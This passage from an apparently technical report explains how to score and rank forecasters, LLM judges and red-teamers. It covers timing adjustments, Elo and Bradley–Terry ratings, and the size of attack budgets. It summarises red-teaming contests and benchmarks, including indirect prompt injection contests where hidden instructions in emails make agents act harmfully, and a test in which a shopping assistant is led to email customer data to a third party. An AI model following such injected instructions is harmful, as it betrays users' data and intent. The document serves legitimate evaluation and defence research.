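Suppose *b*0 is 0, *b*1 is 1.5 and *b*2 is 0.03 per day. For an evaluator of average ability, the model gives:

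60 days left: 1.5 × e^(−1.8) = 0.248, a probability of 0.60

5 days left: 1.5 × e^(−0.15) = 1.291, a probability of 0.90

Now suppose one evaluator gives the truth 0.75 with 60 days left, and another gives it 0.88 with 5 days left. The Brier score favours the late evaluator, by 0.014 to 0.063. Compared with the average for the date, the order reverses:

Early: *z*(0.75) − 0.248 = 0.674 − 0.248 = +0.43

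Late: *z*(0.88) − 1.291 = 1.175 − 1.291 = −0.12

In the tournament data, all but one of the questions became easier as the outcome approached, but at different speeds. Of three questions that Merkle and colleagues plotted, the hardest 80 days before the outcome was no longer the hardest at about 30 days. A single difficulty per question would therefore be wrong for at least some dates.

The curve is smooth, but news about an AI model often arrives all at once, as when the developer publishes its own test results. In that case, an organiser could estimate easiness separately for answers given before and after publication.

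The model also takes the date of each answer as given. An evaluator who answers early only when they have inside information gets credit for answering at a difficult time, even though the question was easy for them. Skipped items raise the same problem, and the safest way to avoid it here is to assign the dates.

### How the model performed

Merkle and colleagues tested the model on the 241 frequent forecasters and 133 questions described earlier. They deleted 30% of the forecasts at random, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the deleted ones. The model explained 43% of the variance in the deleted forecasts. A model with only question effects explained 15%, and one with only forecaster effects explained 5%.

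Not all of the gain comes from timing. Neither of the simpler models accounted for both the question and the forecaster, so the comparison doesn't show how much the dates add once both are included.

Another test resembles the position of a buyer with a new evaluator. The researchers kept only ten forecasts from each person in a random tenth of the group, along with everyone else's forecasts, and estimated those people's skill. They then estimated it again from 66 other forecasts per person, and repeated the exercise 20 times with different people. These are the average correlations between the two estimates:

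| Measure of skill | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's ability estimate | 0.73 |
| Brier score standardised within each question | 0.59 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.48 |

The order was the same in all 20 repetitions. However, Merkle and colleagues compared each measure only with itself. The result shows that the model's estimates are more stable, which matters when there are only ten forecasts, but they could still be measuring the wrong thing. If they partly measured how boldly people state their probabilities, they would be stable because people are habitually bold or cautious.

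There is reason to suspect this, because the model is lenient towards confident errors. Suppose a bold evaluator gives the truth 99% on nine items and 1% on the tenth, while a cautious one gives it 85% on all ten. If the items have equal weights and the answers equal dates, the model ranks the two by their average *z*:

Bold: (9 × 2.326 − 2.326)/10 = 1.86

Cautious: 1.04

The bold evaluator ranks well ahead, although their Brier score is more than four times worse (0.098 against 0.023). In a safety evaluation, the tenth item could be a dangerous model that the bold evaluator had called 99% safe. Merkle and colleagues liked that the statistical model rewards risk-taking, but they concede that it may not penalise people enough for being frequently extreme and wrong. In their data, the ability estimates correlated at −0.84 with forecasters' median Brier scores, which a few terrible forecasts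 barely affect, but only −0.43 with their mean Brier scores.

Evaluators could also exploit this leniency. If an evaluator believes an event has a chance *q* and states *p*, the expected contribution to their average is (2*q* − 1) × *z*(*p*). An evaluator who believes the chance is 60% expects 0.05 for stating 60% and 0.47 for stating 99%. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is not a proper scoring rule. It is therefore safer to tell evaluators that the Brier score will decide their pay, and to use the model afterwards to study the effect of dates.

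### Comparing judgments from the same window

A much simpler method is to compare each judgment only with others on the same question from about the same time. The organiser subtracts the average score in that window from each judgment's score, just as the difficulty-adjusted score subtracts the item's average. Anyone can check the result, and the organiser doesn't have to fit a curve that could be wrong.

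The windows should be narrower near the outcome. In the example above, the average evaluator's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.65 between 60 and 45 days before the outcome, but from 0.83 to 0.93 in the last 15 days. On the *z* scale, the later change is nearly four times as large. If the final window were 15 days long, someone who answered on its last day would still have a clear advantage over someone who answered on its first.

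It is better to have everybody answer at fixed checkpoints, such as 60, 30 and 5 days before the deadline. One forecasting tournament required every competing system to give a daily forecast on every open question. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes its scoring, which first averaged the daily Brier scores within each question and then averaged across questions. Without the first step, a question open for 200 days would have counted 20 times as much as one open for ten. LLM judges can easily answer daily, but few human experts would agree to do so.

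If some evaluators answer only early and others only late, the organiser needs a few who answer in both windows, just as separate blocks of items need anchors. The organiser should also compare early and late scores on the same question. If the questions with distant deadlines happen to be easy, scores pooled across questions can get worse as deadlines approach, even though each question gets easier.

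### Charging evaluators for silence

Evaluators who may choose when to judge can still avoid the hard early period by staying silent. Some scores discourage this by counting the silent days. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) uses four forecasters and a question open for two days to show how much the results depend on the method. The table gives each forecaster's probability for the true outcome and puts the scores on the 0-to-1 Brier scale, where lower is better.

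| Forecaster | Day 1 | Day 2 | Brier score | Score against the same-day median | Time-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from day 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.063 | −0.250 | 0.063 |
| Right from day 2 | silent | 0.75 | 0.063 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| Wrong from day 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.563 | +0.250 | 0.563 |
| Wrong from day 2 | silent | 0.25 | 0.563 | +0.125 | 0.458 |

The plain Brier score averages only the days with a forecast, so nobody gains by starting early. The forecasting company Cultivate Labs subtracts the median forecaster's score on the same day and counts days without a forecast as zero. This rewards the forecaster who was right from day 1, but it ranks the one who was wrong from day 1 last, which the 2020 note considers a flaw because day 1 was harder. The note instead gives each day without a forecast the worst possible score. With that change and somewhat different weights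 for the days, the forecaster who was wrong from day 1 scores 0.56, which is better than the 0.74 of the one who was wrong from day 2.

The last column uses a later proposal from *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025). A silent day gets a penalty of only 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%, and day 2 counts twice as much as day 1. The forecaster who was wrong from day 2 then moves back ahead, so the order of these two depends on the penalty for silence. The lower penalty is easier to defend, since a buyer who hears nothing is in much the same position as one who hears "50%", while a wrong early forecast can mislead the buyer.

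The time-weighted score gives more weight to late errors, so its weights do not reward early accuracy. A forecaster who gives the truth 0.75 on day 1 and 0.25 on day 2 scores 0.40, while one who does the reverse scores 0.23 (lower is better). Forecasting early helps only because the score penalizes forecasters for not giving a forecast. Schuler and colleagues argue that late errors indicate less skill because forecasting has become easier by then, and that someone who is right early and wrong later was probably lucky at first.

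In data from 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions over four years, the choice of weights for different days mattered very little. In regressions of the scores on one another, the coefficient between the time-weighted score and a version with equal weights for all days was 0.99, where 1 would mean that they moved together one for one. Coefficients between the plain Brier score and the scores that account for silence were only 0.63 to 0.69. Brief training in probability and working in ordinary teams improved plain Brier scores but had no clear effect on the other scores, possibly because training and meetings delay the first forecast.

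Schuler and colleagues recommend the time-weighted score partly because it favoured the tournament's teams of superforecasters more than the other scores did. That is weak evidence that it measures skill better, because the same result would appear if superforecasters answered sooner. In their simulations, its advantage over the plain Brier score also disappeared when delays were unrelated to skill. If a contract or a holiday determines when an evaluator starts, penalising the delay only adds noise to the score.

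### When being early is part of the skill

Whether to adjust for timing depends on who chose the date and what the buyer can do with an early answer. If the organiser set the dates, how early an evaluator answered is not evidence about them, and the ranking should remove the effect of timing. The same applies if one auditor got access to a model a month after another.

If evaluators choose when to give their judgments, an early warning can deserve extra credit. Suppose a developer decides on a release 30 days before the outcome is known. A judgment of 0.75 made 60 days before the outcome is known can influence that decision, but a judgment of 0.88 made 5 days before comes too late. Adjusting for difficulty removes the penalty for answering early but does not add a reward. An average evaluator who assigns the true outcome a probability of 0.60 at 60 days gets an ability of 0, and so does an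 average evaluator who assigns it 0.90 at 5 days.

The most direct solution is to score the forecast in place on the day of the decision and count a missing forecast as 50%. Evaluators can then take as long as they like until that date. When there is no single decision date, the organiser can publish each evaluator's date-adjusted accuracy alongside their typical number of days' warning, and let buyers decide how much weight to give early warning. The time a red-teamer takes to find a failure needs a different kind of analysis, because a search can start late and still be quick.

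A time-weighted score suits a buyer who follows the forecasts continuously and cares most about the final weeks. It is a poor fit for release decisions because it gives the most weight to the period after the decision.

### Improving red-teamers and hardening targets

Over longer periods, both the targets and the people who test them change. Suppose a red-teamer succeeds on 50% of attack goals in March and 27% in October, against a target of the same name. Under the Rasch model, the gap between ability and difficulty has fallen from 0 to −1 logit. The red-teamer may have become one logit worse, the target may have become one logit harder, or the red-teamer may have improved by one logit while the target became two logits harder. All three explanations predict the same results, for the same reason that separate groups of evaluators cannot share a scale without a link.

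A saved copy of the March target can supply the link. In October, the red-teamer attacks both versions:

| Date of test | Target version | Success rate | Ability minus difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | March | 50% | 0 |
| October | March | 73% | +1 |
| October | October | 27% | −1 |

The March version has not changed, so the red-teamer has improved by one logit. The two October tests differ by two logits, which is how much the target has hardened. With 50 independent goals per test, the estimated improvement has a standard error of about 0.43 logits, which means that much smaller changes would be hard to detect.

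The saved copy has to contain everything that affects the target's behaviour, including the model, instructions, filters and tools. A provider that keeps an old model available but puts a new filter in front of it has changed the target.

A red-teamer who is given the same goals again may remember what worked in March. The organiser can mix old goals with new ones of similar difficulty and check whether the red-teamer improves on both. Any improvement will still include the effect of what the red-teamer has read about the target since March. Counting that effect is useful to a buyer, but it would be unfair to a rival who was tested only in March.

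An automated red-teamer with fixed weights and no internet access can measure hardening without these complications. If it succeeds on 50% of goals against the March version and 12% against the October version, the target has become two logits harder for it. However, the developer may have blocked only its methods, so using several red-teamers with different methods is better.

Timing is easier to correct for when evaluators judge saved transcripts, because a transcript does not change. Giving an evaluator some of the same transcripts in March and October shows directly whether they have improved, as long as they don't recognise the repeats. Forecasting questions can't be reused this way, which is partly why ForecastBench's 2024 human benchmark has become a weak basis for comparison with later results.

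No correction for timing is necessary if all the red-teamers attack the same version in the same week. Later changes then affect only comparisons with other rounds.

### When a provider replaces an LLM judge

Updating an LLM judge can change both how harshly it scores and how closely it agrees with human scores. In all five of Sunkavalli's comparisons between versions on essay scoring, severity changed by more than chance would explain. Agreement also changed in four of them, though Sunkavalli had expected it to stay about the same. Agreement rose slightly from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and then fell by more from 4.5 to 4.6, so a good record for one version is little guarantee for the next.

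*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) proposes giving the new version a set of saved cases before it scores anything important. What to do next depends on how its scores compare with the old ones. Suppose the old version gave four replies 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10:

- If the new version gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, only the starting point has moved, and adding 1 restores the old scale.
- If it gives 5, 3, 9 and 7, replies have changed places. No formula that converts old scores into new ones can repair this, so the organiser has to score the old cases again with the new version.
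- If it gives 6 to all four, it no longer tells them apart, and the organiser should not use it.

Real scores are noisier than this, so the test needs far more than four cases, and those cases should resemble the work the judge will do.

A judge can also drift when its model stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026), which studies how to distinguish changes in a judge from changes in the system it scores, creates one kind of drift by giving the same judge a stricter prompt. A provider could make such a change without announcing it. The organiser should therefore save the prompt and settings along with the model's exact version, and rescore some anchors in every round.

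Freezing the judge does not guarantee constant accuracy either. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on answers from stronger models were less accurate on answers from weaker ones, although they still did about as well as judges trained on the weaker answers. A frozen judge may face a similar mismatch as the models it assesses change, so each round also needs some new cases with expert verdicts.

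### Ratings that stay fixed and ratings that move

An organiser who runs a ranking for months can give each competitor one rating for the whole period or let the ratings change. The Bradley–Terry model does the former. As *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) sets it out, each competitor has one strength, and:

chance that *i* beats *j* = 1/(1 + e^(strength of *j* − strength of *i*))

For two evaluators, a contest can be a case that both judge on the same date and only one gets right. If the Rasch model holds, the case's difficulty cancels out, including any part that depends on the date, and the formula applies with the evaluators' abilities as the strengths. This makes the contest a form of same-window comparison. Contests between a red-teamer and a target work similarly, with the target's strength as the difficulty.

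Elo ratings, which come from chess, change after every contest:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If two evaluators have equal ratings and *K* is 32, the winner gains 16 points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a larger *K* makes ratings register real changes faster but also makes them noisier. Suppose an evaluator improves by 100 points and keeps facing opponents of fixed strength. With *K* at 32, the rating reflects half the improvement after about 15 contests, but afterwards it still fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 53 points. With *K* at 8, it needs about 60 contests, and the standard deviation is about 26 points.

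Elo also depends on the order of results. Suppose an evaluator starts at 1,500 and every opponent has a fixed rating of 1,500. With *K* at 32, ten losses followed by ten wins give a final rating of about 1,548, while ten wins followed by ten losses give about 1,452. Bradley–Terry gives 1,500 in both cases. The Elo difference is useful if the contests took place over six months, since the evaluator may have improved or declined. If the evaluator judged all 20 cases in one afternoon, in random order, the difference is noise.

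Public rankings of AI models have tended to use Bradley–Terry for this reason. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, uses it because Elo can be sensitive to the order of comparisons. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, uses it instead of Elo because it was more stable.

A competitor's Bradley–Terry rating can change even when that competitor has no new results. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), adding one model to a tournament raised DeepSeek V3's rating from 1,963 to 1,981. Its rating under TrueSkill, a system Microsoft developed for matching video-game players, fell from 492.0 to 489.4. The paper presents this as evidence that TrueSkill is more stable, but the two scales have different units, so the numbers alone don't show which rating moved more.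 Part of such a shift may come from a change in the scale's zero point, which the organiser can prevent by fixing one reference competitor's rating.

Other systems record how uncertain each rating is. Glicko-2 gives every competitor a rating deviation, which grows while they are inactive, and a volatility, which measures how erratically their results change. With the usual starting volatility of about 10 points per rating period, a deviation of 50 points grows to about 62 after 12 periods without a contest. This suits a human expert who returns after a year, because their old rating should be trusted less. TrueSkill also represents each skill as a bell curve instead of a single number.

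Elo and Glicko estimate a competitor's skill in June from results up to June. TrueSkill Through Time, which Dangauthier and colleagues introduced in 2007, also uses later results to revise the June estimate. If an evaluator does very well from July onwards, a few poor results in June lower the June estimate less. TrueSkill Through Time is therefore better for reconstructing who was best at a given time, but its past ratings keep changing as new results arrive, which can be awkward if buyers have already acted on them.

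An LLM judge with fixed weights, prompt and settings can reasonably have one Bradley–Terry strength while the work stays similar. People and regularly updated systems need ratings that can change over time. With either kind of rating, contest results depend only on differences in strength, so if every evaluator improves by the same amount, the ratings don't change. To detect progress across the whole field, the organiser has to include some unchanged competitors and hold their ratings fixed.

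## Ranking red-teamers whose targets differ in strength

A red-teamer who achieves one in four attack goals against a well-defended system may be better than one who achieves three in four against a weak system. To compare them, the organiser has to decide what counts as a success, give both the same number of tries, and adjust for the strength of their targets.

### What a red-teamer's accuracy can mean

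Red teaming has no standard definition of success, as *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out. An organiser can count the share of goals that a red-teamer reaches, the share of their reports that prove valid, the number of distinct failures they find, or how severe those failures are. These measures can disagree. Suppose red-teamers U and V spend a week on the same target:

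| | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 200 | 15 |
| Valid reports | 40 (20%) | 12 (80%) |
| Distinct failures | 24 | 10 |
| Severe failures among these | 2 | 5 |

V scores higher on validity, but U finds more distinct failures. If each report takes an hour to check, the buyer spends 185 more hours checking U's reports than V's and gets 14 more failures. U is the better choice if an average failure is worth more than about 13 hours of checking. But U's extra failures are mostly minor. If a severe failure matters more than about six times as much as a minor one, V's findings are worth more even before counting the time spent checking. It is better to publish all four numbers, because any one of them alone would obscure these tradeoffs.

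The rules of a contest also affect what its success rate measures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people tried to make AI agents follow harmful instructions hidden in outside material such as emails. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions, and the higher figure partly reflects how well people recognised their own successes.

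Distinct failures are hard to count. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but a reworded copy would still have counted as new. They also found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so one good idea could produce many successes. An organiser who wants to reward variety has to group successes by underlying weakness, and that grouping can be wrong, adding to the grader errors described earlier.

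### The effect of repeated attempts

*HarmBench* (2024), a standard test for automated red-teamers, defines the attack success rate as the percentage of test cases that make the target fail. Other studies count a goal as reached if any of several tries succeeds. If each try has a chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

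| Tries | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 92% | over 99.9% |

A red-teamer who has a 5% chance of success per try and gets 50 tries at each goal will reach 92% of goals. One who has a 20% chance per try but gets only one try at each goal will reach 20%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison like this in the literature. A paper introducing a new attack method reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an established one. But the new method had 392 tries per goal and could keep the best response, while the established method had one try. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

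The formula converts one budget into another only if every goal is equally hard. Suppose a red-teamer succeeds on 5% of single tries. If the chance is 5% on every goal, 50 tries at each will reach 92% of the goals. If tries always succeed on one goal in 20 and never on the others, 50 tries will still reach only 5%, and the true figure could be anywhere between. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied a target's settings, the single-try rate mostly stayed near 20%, but the share of goals reached within 49 tries rose considerably because more of the goals had at least a small chance of success.

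The organiser should therefore announce one budget in advance and log every attempt. If red-teamers have already had different budgets, the organiser can count only the first ten attempts of each, although this is unfair to someone who expected 50 and used the first ten to explore.

Repeated attempts can also make a red-teamer look skilled. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests, described earlier, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, unchanged. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attack methods, the best method reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only approximate. A red-teamer's success rate means little without the rate an unskilled red-teamer would get with the same number of tries. This baseline serves the same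 purpose as the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price.

### Contests between red-teamers and targets

Elo ratings offer a way to allow for the target's strength. They treat an attempt as a contest, which the red-teamer wins if the target fails and the target wins otherwise. Both have ratings on the same scale, and the red-teamer's expected result is:

1 / (1 + 10^((target's rating − red-teamer's rating)/400))

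For a red-teamer rated 1,500:

Against a target at 1,700: 1/(1 + 10^0.5) = 0.24

Against a target at 1,300: 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 0.76

With the update rule described earlier and *K* at 32, a red-teamer gains 32 × (1 − 0.24) ≈ 24 points for beating the stronger target and about 8 for beating the weaker one. A red-teamer loses about 8 points after a loss to the stronger target and about 24 after a loss to the weaker one.

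A red-teamer who wins 24% of contests against the stronger target and one who wins 76% against the weaker target are equally good, since both perform at 1,500. A third red-teamer who wins 40% against the stronger target performs at about 1,630 and should rank above both.

Elo is the Rasch model in different units. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives the conversion as 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points per logit. As with evaluators, ratings are comparable across groups of red-teamers only if the groups share some targets or have other links.

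Every contest also needs to allow the same number of tries. Allowing 50 tries instead of one can raise the chance of success from 5% to 92%, a gain of 5.4 logits, or about 940 Elo points, which is far more than most differences in skill. Treating every try as a separate contest avoids this problem, but then someone who learns from 49 failures and succeeds on the fiftieth try gets 49 losses and one win. It is usually fairer to define a contest as one goal, one target and a fixed number of tries.

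### Rating the goal as well as the target

Even against one target, some goals are harder than others. LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena*, a public game that the group behind Chatbot Arena launched in 2024, dealt with this by rating players, models and prompts together. In each round, a player tried to make a model say a particular "bad word", and the prompt specified the word. The rating system, called Extended Elo, uses this formula:

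ln(odds that the player wins) = player's strength − model's strength − prompt's strength

Suppose a player has a strength of 1 and the model has a strength of 0.5. On a prompt with a strength of 1, the player has a 38% chance of winning. On an easier prompt with a strength of −0.5, the chance is 73%. After each round, all three strengths change by the same amount, which is proportional to the difference between the actual and expected results. If the player wins, the player's strength goes up and the model's and the prompt's go down.

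The organiser could instead treat each combination of model and prompt as a separate opponent. With 20 models and 50 prompts, that would mean estimating 1,000 strengths instead of 70, so most opponents would have very few results. Estimating only 70 assumes that a prompt adds the same difficulty, in logits, for every model. The organiser also has to fix the zero of the scale, as in the Rasch model, but here for both the prompts and the models.

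LMSYS's definition counts a forfeited round as a win for the player. This is probably a slip, since players could otherwise climb the ranking by giving up. *RedTeam Arena*, a version of the announcement by Angelopoulos, Vivona and colleagues on the LMArena blog, calls the result the Extended Online Arena Score. LMSYS promised to describe the method more fully and release the data. The model is sensible for a contest with many goals, but neither version of the announcement tests whether the ratings predict new rounds, so neither is evidence that the model ranks people well.

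### Whether capability predicts the result

If general capability determined who wins, an organiser could estimate ratings before any contest took place. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested this on more than 600 pairs of language models, with 22 models as attackers and 29 as targets. Each pair worked on 50 goals from HarmBench with up to 25 tries per goal, and the researchers kept the best result from four attack programs. They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and defined the gap as the log-odds of the attacker's score minus the log-odds of the target's. The median trend across targets was:

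ln(odds of success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If an attacker scores 62% on the test and its target scores 38%, the gap is about 1, and the formula predicts that the attacker will reach about 72% of the goals. The prediction falls to 31% if the scores are equal and to 7% if they are reversed.

The attackers' average success rates correlated strongly with their test scores (above 0.84). Capability also explained 83% of the variation in how vulnerable the targets were, but only after the researchers excluded four early Llama models, which were much harder to break than their scores suggested. The researchers think safety training made these models more resistant.

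When human red-teamers competed, by contrast, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a target's capability and its robustness. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a highly capable model, succeeded in 8.5% of attempts, the highest rate of the 13 models, while Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest at 0.5%. Dziemian and colleagues studied hidden instructions to agents, whereas Panfilov and colleagues studied harmful requests to chat models, but a buyer may need red-teamers for either kind of work. A test score is a reasonable first guess at an automated red-teamer's ability, but the organiser should measure a target's strength from actual attacks.

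Panfilov and colleagues also predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as targets improve. They represent a human as an attacker with an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, which assumes that people attack like a language model with the same score. They acknowledge that people can apply what they learn on one goal to another, which the four attack programs do not capture. A human's rating should come from contests too.

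### Leaderboards that give every success the same credit

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* ran for a month in spring 2025, and the UK and US government AI safety institutes judged it. Participants tried to make 22 anonymous models show 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. The main leaderboard counted successes, called breaks, and speed decided ties. Each person could score only once for each combination of model and behaviour, so repeating an easy break earned no extra points. Automated judges gave instant verdicts, which participants could appeal to human experts.

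Every break earned the same credit, however strong the model. In Gray Swan's (2025) results, 1.47% of chats with the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended in a break, compared with 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. The difference is about 1.5 logits, or 270 Elo points. This is only a rough measure of the models' relative strength because participants could choose where to spend their effort. However, anonymous model names would have made it harder to seek out models known to be weak.

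The top five participants tied at 924 breaks each. Since 924 is 44 × 21, they had probably broken all 44 behaviours on 21 of the 22 models. If so, giving more credit for stronger models would not have separated them, because they had all broken the same ones. Speed alone decided their order, and only harder targets could have shown whether one was more able than another. Prize money did not follow that order. The person in fourth place won $9,262 in total, more than the winner's $7,332, because other prizes rewarded things like being the first to break a model on a whole week's set of behaviours.

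Lower in the ranking, the equal credit matters more. Someone with 400 breaks on the weaker models ties with someone who has 400 on the stronger ones. A model like Extended Elo could correct this, but the organiser would need to know which combinations each person attempted. Otherwise a missing break could mean that the person failed or never tried.

Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, a weekly training arena, also gives a flat ten points per break, so a red-teamer's total reflects how often they take part as well as their skill. Gray Swan's contests with hidden instructions now recur, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round, so linking ratings across rounds will require some repeated goals or saved targets.

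Some contests avoid the problem by giving everybody the same targets. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, participants rotate through all the models in 25-minute sessions. They are ranked by the number of tasks they complete, with ties broken by success rate. Participants choose their own tasks, so task difficulty can still differ.

In the contest described in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024), teams built defences and attacked those of other teams. Each team scored zero on its own defences, but its total left out its two lowest scores. Since a team could enter at most two defences, entering them did not put it at a disadvantage.

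### Tests for automated red-teamers

Organisers can reset a target and give every automated red-teamer exactly the same challenge. Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025), in *AIRTBench*, gave 12 language models 70 security challenges, most of them with ten runs each. Each challenge hides a string of text called a flag, and a model succeeds by submitting the correct one. This leaves no room for a lenient judge. The top three models are now well out of date, but their results show how the choice of measure can change the order:

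| Model | Challenges solved at least once | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.4% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.7% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 48.6% | 36.9% |

Gemini solved more challenges than GPT-4.5, but a smaller share of its runs succeeded. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 during the study, so it had only about five runs per challenge, and Gemini had about twice as many chances to solve each one.

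The organiser can correct for this by calculating the chance that five of Gemini's ten runs, picked at random, include a success. That chance is 50% for a challenge that Gemini solved once in ten runs and 78% for one that it solved twice. Adding up these chances over all 70 challenges gives the number Gemini would be expected to solve with five runs each. The share of successful runs needs no such correction, although GPT-4.5's lead of 2.6 points on that measure is small.

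Capturing a flag is a clear success, but many real failures are harder to verify. An agent may say that it has sent a confidential file when it hasn't, or send the file without mentioning it. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests commercial and open-source red-teaming services by checking what actually happened. It has 46 scenarios based on ten real applications, including a shopping assistant and a coding agent. In one, the attacker tries to make the shopping assistant email a customer's order details to a third-party seller. A separate program inspects the outgoing email and ignores the service's own claim of success.

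Zhou and colleagues also distinguish a target that resists an attack from an attack that never reaches the target, for example because the connection timed out. If an organiser counts both as losses for the red-teamer, the target will seem stronger than it is. *GreyZone* does not yet provide a ranking. The researchers have connected four services to it, but their two preliminary case studies use only one, Promptfoo.

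### Manual and automated attempts

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) compared people who typed attacks by hand with people who used scripts. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from the platform that also supplied *AIRTBench*. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. They solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used any automation and 47.6% of those they worked on entirely by hand.

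The mix of challenges does not explain this gap of about 22 percentage points. Applying manual users' success rate on each challenge to the automated users' mix of challenges, using the paper's rounded figures, gives about 48%, almost the same as the actual manual rate.

The number of attempts is a more likely explanation. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The automated figure cannot be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset. If the manual average is correct, the automated average is closer to 72 attempts, which is still nine times the manual average.

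The number of attempts also helped determine which sessions counted as automated. The researchers initially labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a statistical classifier and LLM judges for less obvious cases. Somebody who gave up after five tries therefore probably counted as a manual failure. People who can write scripts may also be better at security work overall.

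Mulla and colleagues suggest that combining human creativity with automation may work best. In their data, users who relied on automation alone solved 76.9% of challenges, while those who mixed manual and automated work solved 63.1%. These rates do not directly show an advantage for the combination, but people may turn to scripts after failing by hand, in which case the mixed group would have had more of the challenges its members found difficult. A fair test would assign challenges to manual or automated work at random, with the same limit on attempts or hours.

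### When one strength per target is not enough

If we give each target a single strength, we assume that all red-teamers find the same targets hard. There is some evidence for this. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the contest with hidden instructions. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around. We would expect this if the models differed mainly in overall strength.

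*AIRTBench* shows that the order of the red-teamers can depend on the type of work, which a single rating for each model would hide. On challenges that involve manipulating a language model through its input, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 59.0% of runs and GPT-4.5 in 44.1%. On challenges that involve fooling an image classifier, Gemini succeeded in 27.5% and GPT-4.5 in 48.8%. If a buyer needs only these two kinds of work, Gemini is the better choice when more than about 59% of the work involves manipulating language models.

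Some apparent specialisation is luck. Dawson and colleagues point out that only DeepSeek R1 solved one challenge and only Gemini 2.5 Pro solved another of the same type, each in one run out of ten. If two models each have a 5% chance of solving a challenge in any one run, there is a 48% chance that exactly one of them will solve it when each gets ten runs.

Similar targets can also distort a single rating. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the spring 2025 challenge, found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

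If a contest includes five models from one family, a red-teamer who knows that family's weak point can collect five wins for one discovery. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Elo ratings are vulnerable to this kind of redundancy. The organiser can reduce the problem by giving each family the same total weight.

The same approach works for types of goal. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which ranks AI agents that play games, divides the weight of each result by the number of results for that game, so a game with 5,000 results counts no more than one with 500. It also publishes a separate table for each game. Red-teamers could similarly get a rating for each type of goal, plus an overall rating that weights the types equally or according to the buyer's needs.

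Separate ratings need enough contests to be reliable. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attacks through outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%, so the same number of attempts would give far fewer successes for comparing specialists in direct attacks. Where results are sparse, the organiser can keep one overall rating and compare each red-teamer's results on each type of goal with what that rating predicts. If somebody wins 60% of contests of one type when their rating predicts 40%, and the gap persists on new goals, they deserve a separate rating for that type.

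## Ranking red-teamers by the time and effort they need

Success rates can't distinguish between red-teamers who all succeed, such as the five who tied for the lead in Gray Swan's 2025 challenge. The time each red-teamer needs to find the first failure can still distinguish them.

The order depends on how the organiser measures time, though. Suppose J and K are people who charge $200 an hour, L is an automated red-teamer, and all three find the same failure in the same target:

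| Red-teamer | Hours since the contest opened | Active hours | Attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 30 | 6 | 90 | $1,200 |
| K | 80 | 4 | 400 | $800 |
| L | 5 | 5 | 9,000 | $300 |

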